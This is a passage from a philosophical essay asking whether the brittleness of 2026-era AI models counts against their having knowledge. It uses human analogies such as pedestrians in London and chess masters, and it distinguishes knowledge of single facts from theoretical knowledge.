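The fourth premise is too simple for the models of 2026. They are far less brittle than the specialist systems that Radford and colleagues criticized, at least in the range of inputs they can handle, and they are improving. But their robustness is uneven, and success on a new problem can depend heavily on the software around the model. The best-supported explanation for the progress so far is varied training data, not the absence of a specific task. The evidence comes mainly from image models, and there is no equally clean experiment on large language models.

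The inference from brittleness to a lack of knowledge depends on the sixth premise, which is too strong. Many London crossings have "LOOK RIGHT" painted on the road because visitors from countries that drive on the right tend to look left first. Most of these visitors know that British traffic comes from the other side, but they fail to act on this knowledge under time pressure in a street that otherwise looks familiar. Similarly, chess masters know chess, and after a few seconds they can remember a position from a real game better than weaker players can, but they lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

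Human brittleness doesn't excuse every model failure. How much a failure counts depends on what changed and on what the model supposedly knows. If a model stops recognizing that Berlin is the capital of Germany when the sentence is full of typos, it may have been unable to read the sentence, as a person might be with bad handwriting. But if it names Hamburg after a clear rewording that keeps the meaning, that counts directly against its knowing the capital, at least on accounts of knowledge that require a stable belief.

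Failure in a new situation is much stronger evidence against theoretical knowledge, which by definition has to extend to new cases, than against knowledge of a single fact, such as the name of a capital, which doesn't change with the situation. That is why the orbit network's failure to transfer to new tasks was a serious weakness, and why potemkin understanding is worrying even when every definition is correct. For the same reason, a model's consistent answers to reworded textbook questions should not reassure a doctor with an unusual patient. They show that the model's knowledge of the textbook is robust, but the doctor needs principles that still work when the facts of the case are new.
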